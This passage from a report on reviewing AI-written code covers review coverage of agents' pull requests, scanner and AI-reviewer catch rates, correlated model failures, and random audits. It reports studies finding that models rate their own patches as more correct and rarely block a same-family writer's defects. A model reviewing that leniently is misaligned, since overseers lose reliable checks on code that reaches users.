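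When review misses a defect, the loss is at least the time needed to fix it later. At Nichols's avionics organisation, a defect took 0.13 hours to fix if a colleague found it by reading the code, and 3.94 hours if it wasn't found until system testing. Any harm to users would add to that loss.

### How much review agents' code receives

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents to popular GitHub projects. AI alone reviewed another 23%, and people helped review the remaining 16%.

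Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones. That gap is much smaller than the one in the figures above, which seem to show that people neglect agents' code. The comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Someone can write an instruction such as "fix the failing test" without reading the code, and can also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting.

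Code also seems to be getting less human attention as output grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code. At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling. Yet AI code can take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code.

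### What scanners and AI reviewers catch

Scanners are cheap, and Nichols found that they reduced both defects and total development time. But they are a poor way to tell whether a particular piece of code is vulnerable. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran versions of CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep on 20,000 C and C++ cases, half from before a security fix and half from after one. A useful scanner should report more problems in the vulnerable versions. Random guessing would rank a vulnerable case above a fixed one 50% of the time, and these scanners did so between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time. The test is harsh, since a fixed file may still contain other real weaknesses, but it shows that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety. Semgrep also had parsing or timeout problems in 79% of cases while reporting that every run had succeeded.

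Results also depend on the language. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) found that, on average, 80.3% of Rust scanners' warnings were false and none of the scanners correctly reported a deadlock or a buffer overflow.

AI reviewers can judge whether code does what someone asked for. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, gave them 174 pull requests from Python projects that had each introduced a known bug. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 agent-written patches to Django that had passed the original tests, but stronger tests and manual checks showed that 55 were wrong.

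| Reviewer | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents tested by Pereira and colleagues (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini) | 33% of known bugs | No rate for correct code |
| Gemini Code Assist, same test | 8% of known bugs | 22% of comments not useful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, tested by Shen and colleagues | 53% of wrong patches | 6% of correct patches |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort, same test | 22% of wrong patches | 6% of correct patches |
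| Dong's standard reviewer, eight readings | 30% of defective functions | 16% of correct functions |

Gemini usually made sensible comments but missed nearly all the known bugs, so developers' approval of a reviewer's comments is a poor measure of how many bugs the reviewer catches. The best agents did better on high-severity bugs, finding 46% to 49% of them.

A catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. When Dong added one sentence asking the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the reviewer's catch rate rose by 31 percentage points and its false-alarm rate rose by 21. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), filtering out doubtful comments lowered the false-alarm rate from 88% to 75%, but it also lowered the share of key bugs found from 31% to 20%.

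Developers reject many AI review comments in everyday use. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply and found that developers rejected 56.3% and accepted 36.4%. However, only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments had replies, and people may be more likely to answer a comment they disagree with.

Price rarely limits the use of AI review. A medium-effort review by Opus 5.5 cost about nine cents. Moving from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch caught, and moving from medium to high cost $2.30. Returns diminish steeply, but both amounts are far less than the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time. The catch rates are less certain because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. Accepting some of those patches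 may have been reasonable.

### Whether similar models miss the same faults

If a team already catches 60% of defects and an AI reviewer catches 53% of the rest, the total rises to 81%. That would almost meet the 82% target for tripled volume in the most favourable case above. But the calculation assumes that the AI reviewer catches defects everything else missed as often as it catches defects in general, which is doubtful when a similar model wrote the code and its tests.

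*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if an agent misreads a request, its code and tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. Separate attempts can also fail for the same reason. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes 34 partly correct programs for one problem that failed in 16 different patterns, most of them due to the same flawed approach.

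Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair also found fewer errors than the 64% expected from two independent reviewers with the same individual catch rates. The exact figures are uncertain because Song could not verify some of the same-model records and matched findings to errors automatically.

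Dong's results show that a reviewing model can flag a defect without blocking the code. A Claude model wrote the defective functions. An OpenAI reviewer blocked 30.0% of them, while a second, stronger Claude model blocked only 3.6%. When advisory findings also counted, the Claude reviewer caught 59.1% and the OpenAI reviewer 34.5%, though the Claude reviewer's false-alarm rate was also higher. The Claude reviewer evidently could detect some of the writer's mistakes, but it rarely marked them as serious.

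Models may also review their own code too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that they rate their own patches as more correct than identical patches credited to other models. *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that when the author isn't named, much of a model's apparent preference for its own code is a preference for well-documented code.

Changing the review model can't supply missing facts about the business. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers from several model families looked for code that was wrong only by an industry's conventions, such as an insurance calculation that used 365 days in every year. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on how obscure the convention was. For these bugs, a written rule or a person who knows the business will help more than a second model. For other code, a separate review session with a capable model from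 another company is an inexpensive precaution, although there is little evidence that it works better than a second review by the best available model.

### Allocating review by consequence, language and weakness

In the formula for review hours, the cost of an escape has the same effect as the number of defects, but costs vary far more. The table uses the earlier example and changes only c.

| Cost of an escape | Review hours, human defect density | Review hours, 1.5 times that density |
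|---|---|---|
| $50 (a throwaway script) | 0 | 0 |
| $100 (an internal report) | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| $1,000 (an ordinary customer page) | 2.07 | 2.41 |
| $20,000 (a payment system) | 4.57 | 4.91 |

Knowing what the code does therefore matters much more than knowing who wrote it. When reviewers have too few hours for all these reviews, the team can raise w in the formula until the hours fit. This shortens every review by the same amount and drops the least valuable ones.

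Some changes are also much more likely to fail than others. Adams and colleagues describe a model at Meta that can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging the riskiest 10% of all changes. A flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, a far larger difference than any plausible gap between AI and human code.

Meta uses these scores to decide which changes can skip human review. By default, a person's change must be among the safest 5%, while a change from an approved AI routine need only be among the safest 50%. The looser rule for AI makes sense because each routine does a narrow job, such as deleting unused code, and must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. Changes that went through the automated system caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of others, but Meta had selected them for low risk, so this doesn't show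 that automated review is as good as human review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that such a system can mistakenly let a dangerous change skip human review, so people should still check a random sample of the changes it passes.

The type of fault determines which check is worth buying.

| Fault | Automatic check | Where a person should look |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined names, wrong number of arguments | Compiler, type checker and tests | Usually nowhere |
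| SQL injection, outdated encryption | Scanner rule that blocks merging | Requested exceptions |
| Untrusted text in web pages, logs, file paths or shell commands | Scanner to list possible cases | Where each value comes from |
| Memory errors in C and C++ | Tools that watch memory while tests run | Lengths of copied data, and when the program frees memory |
| Wrong business rules or access rights | Tests written from an agreed policy | Whether the code follows the policy |

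Shell commands in AI-generated Python deserve particular attention because models wrote unsafe ones far more often than people did in Improta and colleagues' data. In C, people made more of the most serious mistakes per function, so human code needs at least as much checking for memory errors as AI code. The data-flow weaknesses that models handle badly on Veracode's test need a deliberate security check in any language. General review is unlikely to provide one, since *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments concern security.

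### The same review for everyone, or more for AI?

Good evidence supports giving AI and human code the same review. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged agent pull requests introduced bugs about as often as human ones, or less often. Risk also varies more between tasks than it probably does between AI and human authors. Extra review for labelled AI code would give developers a reason to remove the labels, and some projects already tell Claude Code not to sign its work.

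The main reason to spend extra time reviewing an agent's code is that the reviewer may be the first person to read it, whereas a person who writes 200 lines has read them at least once. At Nichols's business software organisation, developers' checks of their own code removed 24% of its defects. Skipping that step would leave 1.32 times as many defects for the next reviewer, which justifies 14 more minutes of review in the earlier example.

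Someone also has to be able to repair the code later. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects with AI policies generally allow AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. *Comprehension Audits* proposes a stricter check for AI developers. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they couldn't, development of that work would stop until they could. This would show whether anyone understands the code, which a defect count doesn't measure.

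These arguments support requiring someone to read an agent's code before asking a colleague to review it, and then applying the same risk-based rules to all code. The right amount of extra review for AI code depends on the team's own defect rates, so the arguments don't justify a fixed amount for every project.

### Estimating defect rates from a random audit

A team can measure its rates by re-examining changes that it has already merged:

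1. Record how much AI contributed to each change when someone submits it, since nobody can reconstruct this reliably later.
2. Draw a random sample from all merged changes, including those that no one reviewed.
3. Hide the author and any AI signature from the auditors.
4. Give two auditors the same definition of a serious defect, and have them work separately.
5. Record each defect's type, language and likely cost, along with the size of the change.

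The sample size depends on the precision needed. To estimate the share p of changes with a serious defect to within a margin m, with 95% confidence:

```
n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²
  = 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03²
  ≈ 384 changes
```

This assumes that about 10% of changes have a serious defect and that the team wants to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. With 100 changes, the margin would be about six points. If the team samples risky changes more heavily, it has to weight the results to match those changes' real share of the code.

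Comparing AI code with human code takes far more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between defect rates of 10% and 15%, a team would need about 680 changes of each kind, and for rates of 10% and 7.4% it would need about 1,840 of each. Most teams can't check that many, but they can still estimate their overall defect rate and see which types of fault get through. Small samples are also useful for changes that skip human review. If auditors find no serious defects in 100 such changes, the true rate is probably below 3%.

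Auditors miss defects too, and comparing two auditors' lists gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the defects the first one found, so those 15 defects are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together the auditors found 25, leaving about five that neither saw. The true number is probably higher, because both auditors tend to miss the same difficult defects. This problem could be worse if both auditors are AI models.

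The audit also gives an estimate of r. If earlier checks caught 45 serious defects in the sampled changes and missed about 30, r is about 45/75, or 60%. A team can measure an AI reviewer separately by giving it a mix of sound changes and old changes known to have caused bugs, then counting its catches and false alarms.
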